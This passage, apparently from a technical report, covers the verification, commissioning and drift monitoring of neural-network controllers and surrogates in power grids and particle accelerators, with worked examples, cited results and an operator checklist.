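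Penalties, resets and clipping are acceptable when independent protection detects the harmful condition with its own sensors, acts before damage occurs and can stop the plant safely. Training at Injector 2 met these conditions, since the beam ran at about a hundredth of its full power and a trip mainly caused delay. These methods are also acceptable for a task such as aiming a low-power laser, where the worst outcome is a weak signal.

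Protection systems do not prevent damage that builds up below their trip level. At SwissFEL, for example, small beam losses can gradually demagnetise the permanent magnets that produce the X-rays, so a policy could shorten the magnets' life without causing a trip. High beam power also leaves less room for error. Williams and colleagues warn that the 800-kilowatt beam at Los Alamos can burn through its pipe almost instantly.

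On a power grid, protection systems may prevent damage to a line by disconnecting the customers it serves. A learned grid controller restrained only by penalties and clipping should therefore remain advisory until engineers put a tested filter or backup controller between it and the equipment.

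## Proving worst-case limits for neural networks in power grids

For some neural networks, engineers can calculate before deployment how badly any output could break a limit, whereas a safety filter checks a learned controller's actions one at a time during operation. The calculation is possible because a trained network is a fixed formula. Most of this work concerns networks that predict optimal power flow, the cheapest generator settings within the grid's limits.

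### Why a low average error is not enough

The cheapest solution usually runs some line or generator at its limit, like the 70 MW line in the earlier town example. A network whose predictions scatter evenly around that solution exceeds the limit half the time, usually by a little.

Larger overloads occur when errors add up. A neural network typically predicts the output of every generator but one. The last, the slack generator, makes up the difference between supply and demand. If 18 predictions are each 10 MW too low, the slack generator must produce 180 MW more than planned, and the lines next to it must carry that power. Test data may never include such a case. Suppose the errors add up this way only when ten particular loads are all in the top tenth of their ranges. If the loads vary independently, about one in 10 billion random test cases has this pattern.

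The grid's physics can also magnify small errors. Engineers express grid quantities per unit, as multiples of a base value, which for power is usually 100 MW in the test grids below. The current in a line is roughly the voltage difference between its ends divided by its reactance. If the reactance is 0.001 per unit, an error of 0.01 in the voltage difference becomes an error of 10 in the current. *Physics-Informed but Not Physics-Consistent* (2026) found that small voltage errors could cause large power-balance violations in four different neural surrogates. Good results on one kind of limit are weak evidence of good results on another. In *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026), one neural network violated generators' reactive-power limits by a median of 0.03 per unit, but missed active-power balance by a median of 21 per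 unit.

Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, used an optimiser to look for inputs that cause large errors in a power-flow surrogate for a 14-bus grid (a bus is a connection point). The surrogate's mean squared error was 0.0003 on its training data and 0.7 on the inputs the optimiser found. In one case, changing a single generator's voltage setting by 0.04 per unit made the surrogate predict an acceptable voltage at another bus when the true voltage was at least 0.04 below the limit. The optimiser found such a case in 64 of 90 attempts. It searches only locally, so the 26 failures do not rule out such cases.

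### The verification problem

Let d be the list of demands on the grid and D the range of demands in which the network will operate. For each limit i, let vᵢ(d) be the amount by which the network's output breaks that limit, or zero if it does not. The worst-case violation is

V = the largest vᵢ(d) over all d in D and all limits i.

Any bad case that an optimiser finds gives a lower bound on V, but a safety argument needs an upper bound. If V is zero, the network cannot break a limit anywhere in D. If V is 5 MW, engineers know how much margin they need. They can also bound a consequence of the network's decisions instead of the size of a violation. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (2025) looks for the demands at which a network's line-switching decisions would force the grid to cut off the most demand.

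Most of these networks consist of neurons that compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs plus a constant. A neuron is on if z is positive and off otherwise. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the network's output is a linear function of its inputs, and if the grid model is linear too, finding the worst-case demand is easy.

Mixed-integer programming uses this to split the problem into cases. It gives each neuron a variable b that must be 0 or 1. If z can lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, the neuron's output h must satisfy

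h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·b and h ≤ z − l(1 − b).

These conditions force h to equal z when b = 1 and to equal 0 when b = 0. A network with 150 neurons has 2¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, combinations of states, far too many to try. The solver instead fixes the states of a few neurons and calculates an upper bound on the violation across all the cases that remain. If that bound is below a violation the solver has already found, it discards all those cases.

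### Speed against tightness in a two-neuron network

Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and the output

f(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2x).

Splitting into cases shows that the exact maximum is 1. If x is at least ½, only the first neuron is on and the output is 2x − 1, which is at most 1. If x is below ½, only the second is on and the output is 1 − 2x, which is also at most 1.

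Interval bounds are faster to compute but looser. Both 2x − 1 and 1 − 2x lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1 and the sum is at most 2. This bound is valid but twice the real maximum, because it is calculated from each neuron's range separately, and the two neurons can never both be at 1. The looseness can compound in a deep network. If each of four layers doubled the bound, it would be 16 times too large.

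Linear bound propagation bounds each neuron by a linear function of x. For z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2. The first neuron is therefore at most x and the second at most 1 − x, so their sum is at most 1, the exact maximum. The tightness of the bound depends on the lines chosen. The minimum of f is 0. Using the valid lower lines z for the first neuron and 0 for the second gives a bound of −1, while using z/2 for both gives 0. Finding good lines takes extra computation, and in larger networks even the best lines usually leave a gap between the bound and the true value.

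Branch-and-bound combines the two approaches by splitting only where the bounds are too loose. When x is limited to the lower half of its range, interval bounds show that the first neuron is off and the sum is at most 1. The upper half gives the same bound, so one split removes the whole error.

### The first guarantees for power grids

In *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020), Venzke, Qu and colleagues calculated the first worst-case guarantees for networks that predict optimal power flow. They used the linear approximation of the grid equations, which omits voltage limits. Each network had 150 neurons, and each load could vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum. The table gives line overloads in MW, averaged over five trained networks per grid.

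| Buses | Average over test cases | Worst of 100,000 samples | Calculated worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 | 1.35 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162 | 2.07 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
| 300 | 96.13 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

On the 118-bus grid, the worst overload was 33 times the largest overload in the samples and 12% of the grid's maximum demand. In 24 of the 35 networks, the worst overload was on a line connected to the slack generator's bus. The calculation took about five minutes on a laptop.

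The worst cases lay at the edges of the demand range, so networks trained on the full range did much better inside a narrower one. On three grids, removing 8 percentage points from each end of the range cut every worst-case figure to less than a fifth of its original value.

To save time, Venzke and colleagues fixed the state of every neuron that was always on or always off in their samples, which was more than half of the neurons. Such a neuron could still switch at a demand pattern unlike any sample, and the search would then exclude that pattern. Random samples seldom reach the corners of the demand range, so some true worst cases may be higher than the calculated ones.

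The next step was to reduce the violations as well as measure them. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021) penalized violations of generator limits during training, and the worst-case generator violation fell by at least 25%. The penalty still applied only to the training samples.

### Putting the worst case into training

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, penalised violations over the whole demand range. At each training step, they used fast linear bounds to calculate an upper limit on the worst violation, and trained the network to lower it along with the ordinary prediction error. They used the full alternating-current equations and test grids of 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses, again with loads between 60% and 100%.

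It compared two kinds of neural network. A "power" network predicts generator outputs and voltages, and a conventional power-flow calculation then works out the rest of the grid's state. A "voltage" network predicts the voltage at every bus, and simple formulas then give all the flows. The voltage network runs at 6,780 to 60,397 times the speed of a conventional optimiser, while the power network runs at 40 to 140 times that speed.

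After training, a more thorough verifier using branch-and-bound searched for the smallest violation limit it could prove. It tested a limit, then halved the remaining interval depending on whether it had proved that limit. When time ran out, after 100 seconds for the smaller grids and 300 for the larger ones, it kept the last proven limit. The table shows results for the voltage networks, per unit, first without the worst-case penalty and then with it.

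| Buses | Largest generator violation in 5,000 test cases | Proven limit on generator violation | Proven limit on voltage violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.10 → 0.30 | 68.89 → 0.73 | 3.44 → 0.13 |
| 118 | 1.21 → 1.48 | 70.98 → 2.32 | 1.32 → 0.38 |
| 300 | 3.80 → 3.70 | 171.85 → 17.20 | 2.73 → 0.37 |
| 793 | 0.75 → 0.76 | 3,820 → 4.66 | 53.0 → 0.35 |

The penalty greatly reduced the proven limits but not the violations in the test cases. The true worst case lies between the largest violation found in testing and the proven limit. For the 793-bus network without the penalty, that range is 0.75 to 3,820 per unit. The upper figure corresponds to 382,000 MW on a grid with 13,218 MW of demand, so it mostly reflects loose bounds. The penalty clearly made the networks easier to verify, but it is unknown how much safer it made them.

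Giraud and colleagues describe their work as the first to verify neural networks for grids this large against all operating limits. Verification here means calculating an upper bound on every kind of violation. The bound reached zero only for line flows on the 57-bus grid and, in the power network, for generator voltages on the 118-bus grid. On the other grids, the penalty cut the bound on line-flow violations by a factor of 7 to 18. The verifier could not cover line flows for the power networks, because a separate iterative calculation produces them.

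A voltage violation of 0.35 per unit is also far too large for operation, since the permitted band is often only about 0.12 wide. The team accepts that this limit may need to be lower, and suggests clamping generator settings that exceed their range. But if clamping removes 50 MW from one generator, another has to supply it. The voltage networks also do not balance power exactly. On the 793-bus grid, the average mismatch between predicted and actual demand at individual buses rose from 10.5% to 15% with the penalty, so the verified state can differ from the grid's actual state.

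### Verifiers in 2026

Research in 2026 has made networks easier to verify and extended the methods to line outages, but the largest grid among the results described here still has 793 buses. *Rethinking Neural Width for Alternating Current Optimal Power Flow Proxies* (2026) argues for narrower networks because the computation required for branch-and-bound grows rapidly with width. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) proposes certifiable conditions for one network that covers many line outages.

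Verifiers can give wrong answers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round of an annual contest whose problems included networks for optimal power flow. The best tools combined linear bounds computed on graphics processors with branch-and-bound. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which Giraud and colleagues also used, gave one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while the fourth-placed tool gave 94. A long-term aim of the contest is to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, engineers should run a second verifier on any result that a safety case depends on.

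Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the real network rounds every number, so a proof that its output stays just within a limit may not hold. If engineers convert the network to lower precision for a fast chip, they should verify the converted version.

### Learned controllers in a closed loop

A controller's action changes the grid, and therefore the controller's next input, so a safety proof has to cover a sequence of actions rather than a single prediction. Suppose a line can carry at most 100 MW, and a controller raises the flow by 3 MW each minute if the meter reads below 96 MW and otherwise lowers it by 3 MW. The meter can be wrong by up to 2 MW. If the true flow is 97.5 MW, the meter may read 95.5 MW, and the controller then raises the flow to 100.5 MW. A flow of 94.5 MW is also unsafe, because it can reach 97.5 MW in one minute and 100.5 MW in two.

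Reachability analysis works backwards from failure to find every starting state from which some sequence of measurement errors could cause it. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies this method to a simulated rover that steers around obstacles in the dark. The researchers used α,β-CROWN to bound the neural controller's possible actions at each position, given the possible measurement errors, and then calculated which starting states were unsafe. Computing the bounds took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and finding the unsafe states took about 20 seconds. The result is conservative because it allows for every action within the bounds, including some that the controller would never take.

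Random testing was much less reliable. Lin and colleagues also simulated the conventional controller that the neural one imitated, using 10,000 runs with random errors from each starting state. These runs missed many unsafe states, probably because random errors partly cancel, while the errors in the worst sequence keep pushing in the same direction.

The proof holds only for errors within the assumed bound. In a second case, an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway, the team could prove safety for errors up to a bound that contained 99.68% of the errors on the test images, so the proof did not cover the other 0.32%.

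This method can't be used on large grids because they have too many states. It divides each variable into about 100 values, so the rover's three variables give a million states, and ten variables would give 10²⁰. The microgrid proof described earlier avoided this problem by using a barrier certificate, but engineers have to find a suitable certificate first.

### Learned stability conditions

Networks can also help judge whether a grid is stable. Han, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis*, trained networks to produce an energy function, a quantity that never rises as the grid settles after a fault. It works like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl. If the ball starts with too little energy to reach the rim, it stays in the bowl.

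For grids with fewer than 20 buses, a solver checked the energy function over whole ranges of conditions, which amounts to a proof within a small tolerance. For larger grids, the researchers relied on samples, up to 100 million for each of the largest. They argue that success on many small and medium grids almost assures validity on the medium ones. That is an extrapolation, and Venzke's 118-bus result shows that a worst case can lie far from anything in a large sample.

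The same team trained a simpler stability condition for microgrids but checked it only by sampling. The table shows how often microgrids that the condition classed as stable were actually stable.

| Trained on | Tested on 4 buses | Tested on 33 buses | Tested on 123 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 buses | 100% | 63% | 7% |
| 33 buses | 97% | 100% | 24% |
| 123 buses | 100% | 100% | 100% |

By the rule for failure-free trials, a perfect score on 40,000 samples still allows an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, and that limit applies only to settings drawn in the same way. When the researchers removed one bus, the condition trained on 123 buses stayed valid in 40 of 42 cases. In the other two, it classed some unstable settings as stable, so an operator who loses part of a microgrid would need to know which cases those are.

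### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the stated range of demands. Venzke and colleagues left out loads above 100% because the optimisation then often had no solution, but operators most need reliable advice in such conditions. The range can also be too wide. If every load may vary independently between 60% and 100%, the worst case may put neighbouring districts at opposite extremes at the same time, which might never happen. Engineers can exclude such patterns by adding constraints on total or regional demand, if they have good evidence for those constraints.

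The proof also assumes that the grid model is correct. If the model sets a line's limit 10 MW too high, as in the earlier hot-afternoon example, a network with a proven violation of zero can still overload the line by 10 MW. A change in topology can also cause an overload despite the proof. Suppose two identical parallel lines, each with a limit of 70 MW, share a flow of 120 MW. Each carries 60 MW, but if one disconnects, the other has to carry all 120 MW. A proof for the intact grid does not cover this case, so engineers need a separate proof for each topology, or one that includes the outages.

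A proven guarantee can fail when measurements are wrong, even if the model is perfect. Suppose the town's demand is 100 MW but the meters report 90 MW. The neural network assigns 65 MW to generator A and 25 MW to generator B, which is safe for a demand of 90 MW. If generator A supplies the missing 10 MW, its line carries 75 MW and is overloaded. Engineers can account for such errors by letting true and measured demand differ by a stated amount in the calculation, but this makes the problem larger and the bounds looser.

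### Proving in advance or checking each output

The alternative is to check every output as the network produces it. A conventional power-flow calculation takes the network's proposed settings and computes the resulting voltages and flows. If any voltage or flow violates a limit, software repairs the settings or passes the case to a full optimiser. The check doesn't require specifying a range of demands in advance, and it can use the grid's present topology. Like a proof, it depends on the grid model and the measurements being right.

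Repairing a network's output can be simple. If the network proposes 72 MW from generator A and 27 MW from generator B to meet a demand of 100 MW, the software cuts A to 70 MW, which its line can carry, and raises B to 30 MW. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) describes networks with such steps built in, as repair layers that correct an output or completion layers that calculate its missing parts. However, a repair has to change something the operator controls, such as a generator's setpoint, because clipping a predicted line flow changes only the prediction. The software should therefore rerun the power-flow calculation after any repair.

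The cost of each output can also be checked. In linear dispatch problems, a second prediction can provide a guaranteed lower limit on the best possible cost. If the proposed dispatch costs €2,930 an hour and the lower limit is €2,900, the proposal is at most about 1% too expensive. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) applies this to large numbers of dispatch problems.

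For ordinary dispatch, checking each neural network output with a power-flow calculation is better than relying on proven worst-case limits. Operators update settings every few minutes, and the calculation takes a small fraction of that time. Even with it included, the neural networks in Giraud and colleagues' study were 40 to 140 times faster than a full optimiser. The worst-case violations proven for those networks are too large to justify running them unchecked.

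A proof is more useful when checking each output would take too long or nothing could correct a bad output in time. If a power-flow calculation takes 20 milliseconds, testing one dispatch against 10,000 possible outages takes 200 seconds on one processor, which uses up most of the time the neural network saves. A small neural-network controller in a battery inverter may have to act within milliseconds and without a model of the surrounding grid. An exact proof is also more practical for such a controller because it has few inputs and neurons.

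Verification is worth running on larger networks too, even if the proven limit is too high to rely on. When the verifier finds a real violation, it returns the demand pattern that causes it, which engineers can add to the training data and use to test the check and the fallback.

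## Putting a learned controller into service and detecting drift

Tests, limits and proofs apply to one version of a controller and to the plant as it was at the time. Engineers therefore give a new controller authority in stages and keep checking it because the plant changes. Suppose a learned controller steers a proton beam with ten corrector magnets. Every 10 seconds it reads the beam position, uses a surrogate to predict the effect of possible magnet changes and applies the best one. A conventional steering program already does this job and will serve as the fallback.

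### Six stages of commissioning

The figures below are invented for the steering controller. Engineers at a real plant would derive their own from the cost of a mistake.

| Stage | What the controller does | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Computes settings from archived readings | All proposals are within limits, and the surrogate meets its acceptance criteria in every regime |
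| Shadow running | Computes settings from live readings while the existing program acts | 30 days, including a restart, with no late answers and every large disagreement explained |
| Advice | Proposes settings, which an operator applies or rejects | 100 applied proposals had the predicted effect, and operators caught the bad proposals planted in a drill |
| Low-power control | Applies its own settings at 1% of full beam current | 300 separate corrections in each regime without breaking a limit, and the fallback worked whenever engineers triggered it |
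| Limited hours | Runs on staffed day shifts, with the current raised in steps | 20 shifts at full current with losses no higher than under the existing program |
| Routine use | Runs at all hours in the approved regimes | It stays in use only while its monitors stay within their limits |

Replay and shadow running cannot show what the controller's own choices would do. If the existing program sets a magnet to 3 amperes and the learned controller would have chosen 3.5, the next reading shows the effect of 3. Engineers can still check the surrogate's prediction for 3 amperes. Live data also contains faults, such as missing readings, that are absent from a cleaned archive. The Spallation Neutron Source team learned at this stage that its fault predictors were not ready to stop the beam.

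Grid operators can start the advice stage before any learned model is ready. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, a tool in a transmission control room that offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines. Even simple switching plans could cut line congestion by 10% to 20%, according to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025). GridOptions screens its plans with a conventional power-flow calculation, and its developers propose adding machine learning later for speed. When they add a learned model, they can compare its predictions with the results of the power-flow calculation it replaces.

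The number of low-power corrections, 300, comes from the rule for failure-free trials, which puts the failure rate below 1% if none of them fails. The Injector 2 team also started low, training at a hundredth of full current and then raising the current in steps. A grid has no low-power mode, so its operator would start where a mistake matters least, for example with one voltage regulator on a lightly loaded line.

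Published deployment plans differ mainly in what they add to this order. *LC-Opt* (2025), on liquid cooling for data centres, adds testing on a physical rig before shadow running and starts live control on a non-critical part of the plant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires engineers to test the monitoring and the switch back to the previous controller before full deployment.

### Results from live deployments

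At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several learned controllers run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. An amine solution absorbs the gases, and steam then drives them out so that the plant can reuse the solution. Payne (2025) reports in *Yokogawa implements agentic AI for Aramco* that the supplier, Yokogawa, trained the controllers on a simulator, evaluated their reliability and then connected them to the plant's control system. The controllers took over one section after another in three phases, until they ran the core process autonomously.

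*Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant* (Cook, 2025) reports that the unit now uses 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power. These supplier figures are evidence of savings, but they give little information about how often the controllers made a bad move or the plant had to override them. On the grid, Swissgrid's Autopilot similarly moved from decision support to automatic activation in 2025.

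A learned controller can perform much worse in live operation than in simulation, even when nothing dangerous happens. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for a research factory's heating network, which has two combined heat and power units, a boiler and heat storage. Over two days, the simulator matched the measured electricity and gas totals to within 6% and 5% respectively. The controller ran stably on the real network but performed far worse than in simulation.

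Several of the simulator's calibrated values were at the edge of their permitted ranges, which suggests they were compensating for errors elsewhere. A simple rule protected the factory. If the buffer tank leaves its temperature limits (45 to 85 °C during production), the conventional controller takes over until the temperature is back in range.

Some operators repeat part of the approval process during service. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-centre cooling system in which a continually updated digital twin tests candidate policies and experts check them before the policies control the cooling. The system used up to 4.09% less energy than conventional control while meeting its service requirements.

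### Changed inputs and changed responses

Once a controller is in service, it can become wrong because its inputs change (data drift) or because the plant responds differently to the same inputs (concept drift).

The cooling-water model described earlier, which was trained on winter data, shows the difference. In July, the incoming water is 28 °C, 10 degrees warmer than any in the archive, so a distance check flags the input before anyone acts on the prediction.

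Now suppose it is February again and limescale has cut the water flow by 20%. The current is 200 amperes and the incoming water is 12 °C. The archive contains many days with these same values, when the water left at 22 °C. The same heat now goes into less water, so the temperature rises by 10/0.8 = 12.5 degrees and the water leaves at 24.5 °C. The distance from the archive is zero and the model still predicts 22 °C. Only the thermometer on the outgoing pipe reveals the 2.5-degree error, which is five times the usual scatter.

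Data drift does not always make a model wrong. If the water still warms by 10 degrees in July, a model that has learned this rise will predict 38 °C correctly. Rajput and colleagues warn in their 2025 review of continual learning that detectors that monitor only inputs can trigger needless retraining. Engineers can turn some concept drift into data drift by measuring more variables. If they added a flow meter as a third input, the limescale would show up as an unfamiliar flow, but the meter would be one more sensor that can fail.

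A prediction error can be measured only after the controller has acted, so the limits on the controller's actions have to make the first bad action harmless. If a fault predictor aborts the beam, its error can't be measured at all, because nobody can see whether the fault would have happened. Rajput and colleagues recommend proxy measures in such cases. Another option is to let the predictor run without acting during some low-power periods, when a missed fault does little harm.

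### Adding up small errors

A single large error is easy to notice, but slow drift produces many small errors in the same direction. A cumulative-sum monitor adds them up. Let r be the measured beam position minus the predicted one, and suppose that r normally scatters around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm. To detect an average shift of 0.1 mm, engineers subtract half that shift from every error and never let the sum fall below zero:

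S = max(0, previous S + r − 0.05).

In this sequence, a magnet's response changes after the fifth reading, and the predictions become about 0.1 mm too low.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error r (mm) | 0.05 | −0.08 | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.06 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Sum S (mm) | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

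With a limit of 0.4 mm, the monitor raises an alarm at reading 12, the seventh after the change, although no single error reached 0.2 mm. An alarm on single errors, set at three standard deviations (0.3 mm), would have taken about 44 readings on average to detect the same shift.

The limit of 0.4 mm is too low for continuous use. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the sum crosses it by chance about once in 340 readings, or roughly once an hour at one reading every 10 seconds. Doubling the limit to 0.8 mm makes false alarms about 55 times rarer, or one every 53 hours, while the average time to detect the shift only rises from 8 readings to 16. A second sum with the signs reversed catches errors in the other direction. Successive errors on a real machine tend to be similar, which causes more false alarms, so engineers should test the limit on archived errors from trouble-free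 periods.

A drift alarm does not identify the cause. A position monitor whose zero point has moved produces the same errors as a changed magnet, and retraining on its readings would build the fault into the model. Engineers should check the monitor against an independent sensor before retraining.

Some policies choose actions without predicting their results. Engineers can monitor how many steps such a policy needs for each correction, or run a surrogate alongside it only to generate predictions.

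### Drift on real accelerators

The electron beamline of AWAKE, a CERN experiment that accelerates electrons in a plasma, shows how quickly a policy can stop working. In *Towards automatic setup of 18 MeV electron beamline using machine learning*, Velotti, Goddard and colleagues (2022) trained agents on the real machine to produce a small, bright beam spot by setting two solenoids and three quadrupole magnets. After two training phases of about 350 steps each, the agents needed fewer than ten steps to do this, and they still worked well in tests within a few hours of training.

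Weeks or months later, the agents failed to converge, and Velotti and colleagues report that agents were very difficult to reuse even days after training. The likely cause is the electron source. Staff adjust its laser power, alignment and timing before each run or even each day, so the same magnet change could have a different effect on a beam spot that looked the same. The agents did not receive these settings as inputs, and the team lacked the beam time to test agents that did.

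The experiment team instead chose numerical optimisers for operation, which start afresh each time and can need a few hundred steps. A rough calculation supports that choice. If an optimiser needs 200 steps per use, and an agent needs 700 steps of training and then 10 per use, the agent saves time only from the fourth use (740 steps against 800). If the source changes every morning, retraining the agent would save time only with at least four beam setups a day.

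Rajput and colleagues describe other cases. At the Spallation Neutron Source, the average beam current per pulse jumps when operators change the settings and moves gradually for unknown reasons. At a small accelerator, a model's predictions of beam size failed as the laser and the RF cavity drifted away from the conditions in its training data. The orbit at the SPEAR3 storage ring needed frequent retuning, and investigators found that the drift correlated most closely with readings from an ambient temperature sensor, perhaps because the machine expands and contracts. Such readings are an obvious candidate for an extra model input.

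Their review concludes that few learned models developed for accelerators have been deployed, and even fewer have stayed in long-term use. It gives drift as the main reason, along with several practical ones. Models have to produce outputs in time and keep working when input signals fail. Older control systems were not built to run or update them, and the supporting software often gets less money than the research. Data volume is another obstacle. The Spallation Neutron Source produces about 6 million beam-current readings a second, which have to be stored or filtered for retraining.

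This is a judgement by specialists, not a count, but evidence from outside the field supports it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found that many papers labelled "real-world" report only results from simulators or historical data. In the live systems it found, a learned component did one narrow job inside an existing controller or optimiser.

### Retraining, fine-tuning and continual learning

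| Method | What happens | Where it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic retraining | Engineers train a new model on a chosen stretch of data | Slow or seasonal drift | The model gets worse until the next training |
| Fine-tuning | Engineers train the existing model further on recent data | A known change, such as a repair, with little new data | The model loses accuracy in other regimes |
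| Continual learning | Software updates the model as data arrives and tries to preserve what it learned before | Frequent drift with no clear start or end | The running version soon differs from the one engineers tested |

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier skills when a model is trained on new data. Suppose a model predicts beam movement as w times the magnet current, and the true value of w is 0.5 mm per ampere in configuration A and 0.4 in configuration B. Fine-tuning the model on a month of data from B moves w to 0.4. When the machine returns to A, the prediction at 3 amperes is 0.3 mm too low.

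One remedy, called experience replay, mixes stored records from A into the new training data. With equal shares of old and new data, w settles at 0.45 and the error is 0.15 mm in both configurations. Replay therefore works well only if the model can distinguish the configurations, which here requires the configuration as an input. Other methods penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier data. They need no stored records, but they preserve accuracy on earlier data less reliably.

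How much forgetting is acceptable depends on the model's job. A model that only has to describe the machine as it is today can safely forget old data. Rajput and colleagues recommend that surrogates keep old data, because engineers want to reproduce earlier results. For fault predictors, they accept some forgetting in return for faster training, since nobody can rely on the old model while its replacement is training.

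Fine-tuning has worked on real plants. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a controller that regulates acidity in open photobioreactors, which use light to grow microorganisms. It learned first from a PID controller's records and was then fine-tuned daily on the real plant. It tracked the target better and with less control effort.

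There is less evidence for continual learning at accelerators. Anzalone describes a controller for the orbit of the NSLS-II electron storage ring that kept improving over long simulated runs as its model followed the drift. On the real ring, the team refitted the model only once, after which the orbit error was about 1 micrometre, compared with 5 micrometres for the conventional correction. Researchers have also trained a policy for the AWAKE line across many versions of the machine, so that it can adapt to hidden changes within three to six steps.

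All three methods can fail if the new data comes from running the controller. A controller that holds the beam steady leaves the same gaps in the archive as careful operators do. This problem is worse for fault prediction. Suppose a predictor correctly aborts the beam before 50 of 100 faults. The records then contain 50 faults and 50 aborted pulses with no fault after them. If engineers label the aborted pulses as normal, the next model learns to classify the clearest warning signs as normal.

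Engineers should therefore record which controller chose each setting, leave aborted pulses unlabelled and keep some data from other controllers in every training set. Small random changes to the settings also help, as in the earlier regulator example.

### Every update is a change to the plant

A retrained controller may behave differently in conditions where the old one was safe. Engineers should rerun the acceptance tests on old regimes as well as new ones, and recalibrate the uncertainty intervals on the new model's errors. They should also repeat any proof, because the earlier one covered only the old weights. A version with the same inputs and outputs can restart at replay and move quickly through shadow running and low-power control. A version that takes a new input or controls a new device should repeat every stage.

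In *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026) report how their company, Liveline Technologies, automatically monitors and retrains models in car-industry plants that process polymers. Since 2023 the company has come to manage more than 200 pairs of models, each a surrogate and a policy trained on it. Software checks the models weekly and starts an average of 3.2 retraining cycles per product per quarter, 68% of them after changes to equipment or process and 32% after a fall in performance. A plant can act on known changes without waiting for errors to build up.

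Only 78% of the retrained models pass a test on held-out production runs. A new model must also beat the one in service and meet fixed minimum standards. A PID controller runs in parallel and can take over if needed. The company reports no safety incidents from learned control, and process capability 10% to 25% higher than with PID control. Process capability is the distance from the average to the nearest quality limit, divided by three standard deviations. Part of the comparison with PID control uses the surrogate's own simulations, so it is weaker evidence than a live trial.

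A penalty for settings that differ from those used in the past makes up half of the weight in a policy's score. When the company removed this penalty at one plant for six months, operators overrode 23% of policies that had passed every other test. That figure is imprecise at best, because the sample was only 15 policies and 23% of 15 is not a whole number. However, the penalty favours familiar settings even where unfamiliar ones would be better.

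The previous version of the learned controller should stay installed so that operators can return to it within a minute. That helps if the update is faulty. But if the plant has changed, the old version may be wrong too, and the conventional controller is the safer choice.

Each update needs a record of the training data, the test results, the reason for the change and the person who approved it. During operation, the log should include the inputs, the proposed action, any change made by the safety filter and the model version. Few companies seem ready for this. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) cites an expert who said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

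### A checklist for the steering controller

The limits here are invented, as before. Any operator on shift may switch the controller off without asking, and only the machine protection engineer may change a beam-loss trip level.

| Signal | Limit | Response | Responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest archived record | Larger than for 99% of familiar cases | Return to the conventional steering program | Shift operator |
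| Cumulative sum of prediction errors | 0.8 mm in either direction | Return to the conventional program and check the sensors before retraining | Model engineer |
| Readings outside the 90% intervals | More than 15% of the last 500 | Recalibrate and review each regime | Model engineer |
| Actions changed by the safety filter | More than 5 in an hour | Return to the conventional program and inspect the log | Controls engineer |
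| Late or missing answer | Any | Reject the action and use the fallback | Controls engineer |
| Disagreement with an independent position monitor | 0.3 mm | Suspend learned control and test both monitors | Beam instrumentation specialist |
| Beam loss | Half the trip level | Switch off learned control and lower the current | Shift operator |
| Repair, restart or new beam configuration | Any | Run in shadow for a day before returning to control | Operations coordinator |
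| New model version | Any change to weights, inputs or software | Rerun the tests, keep the old version ready and sign the record | Head of operations |
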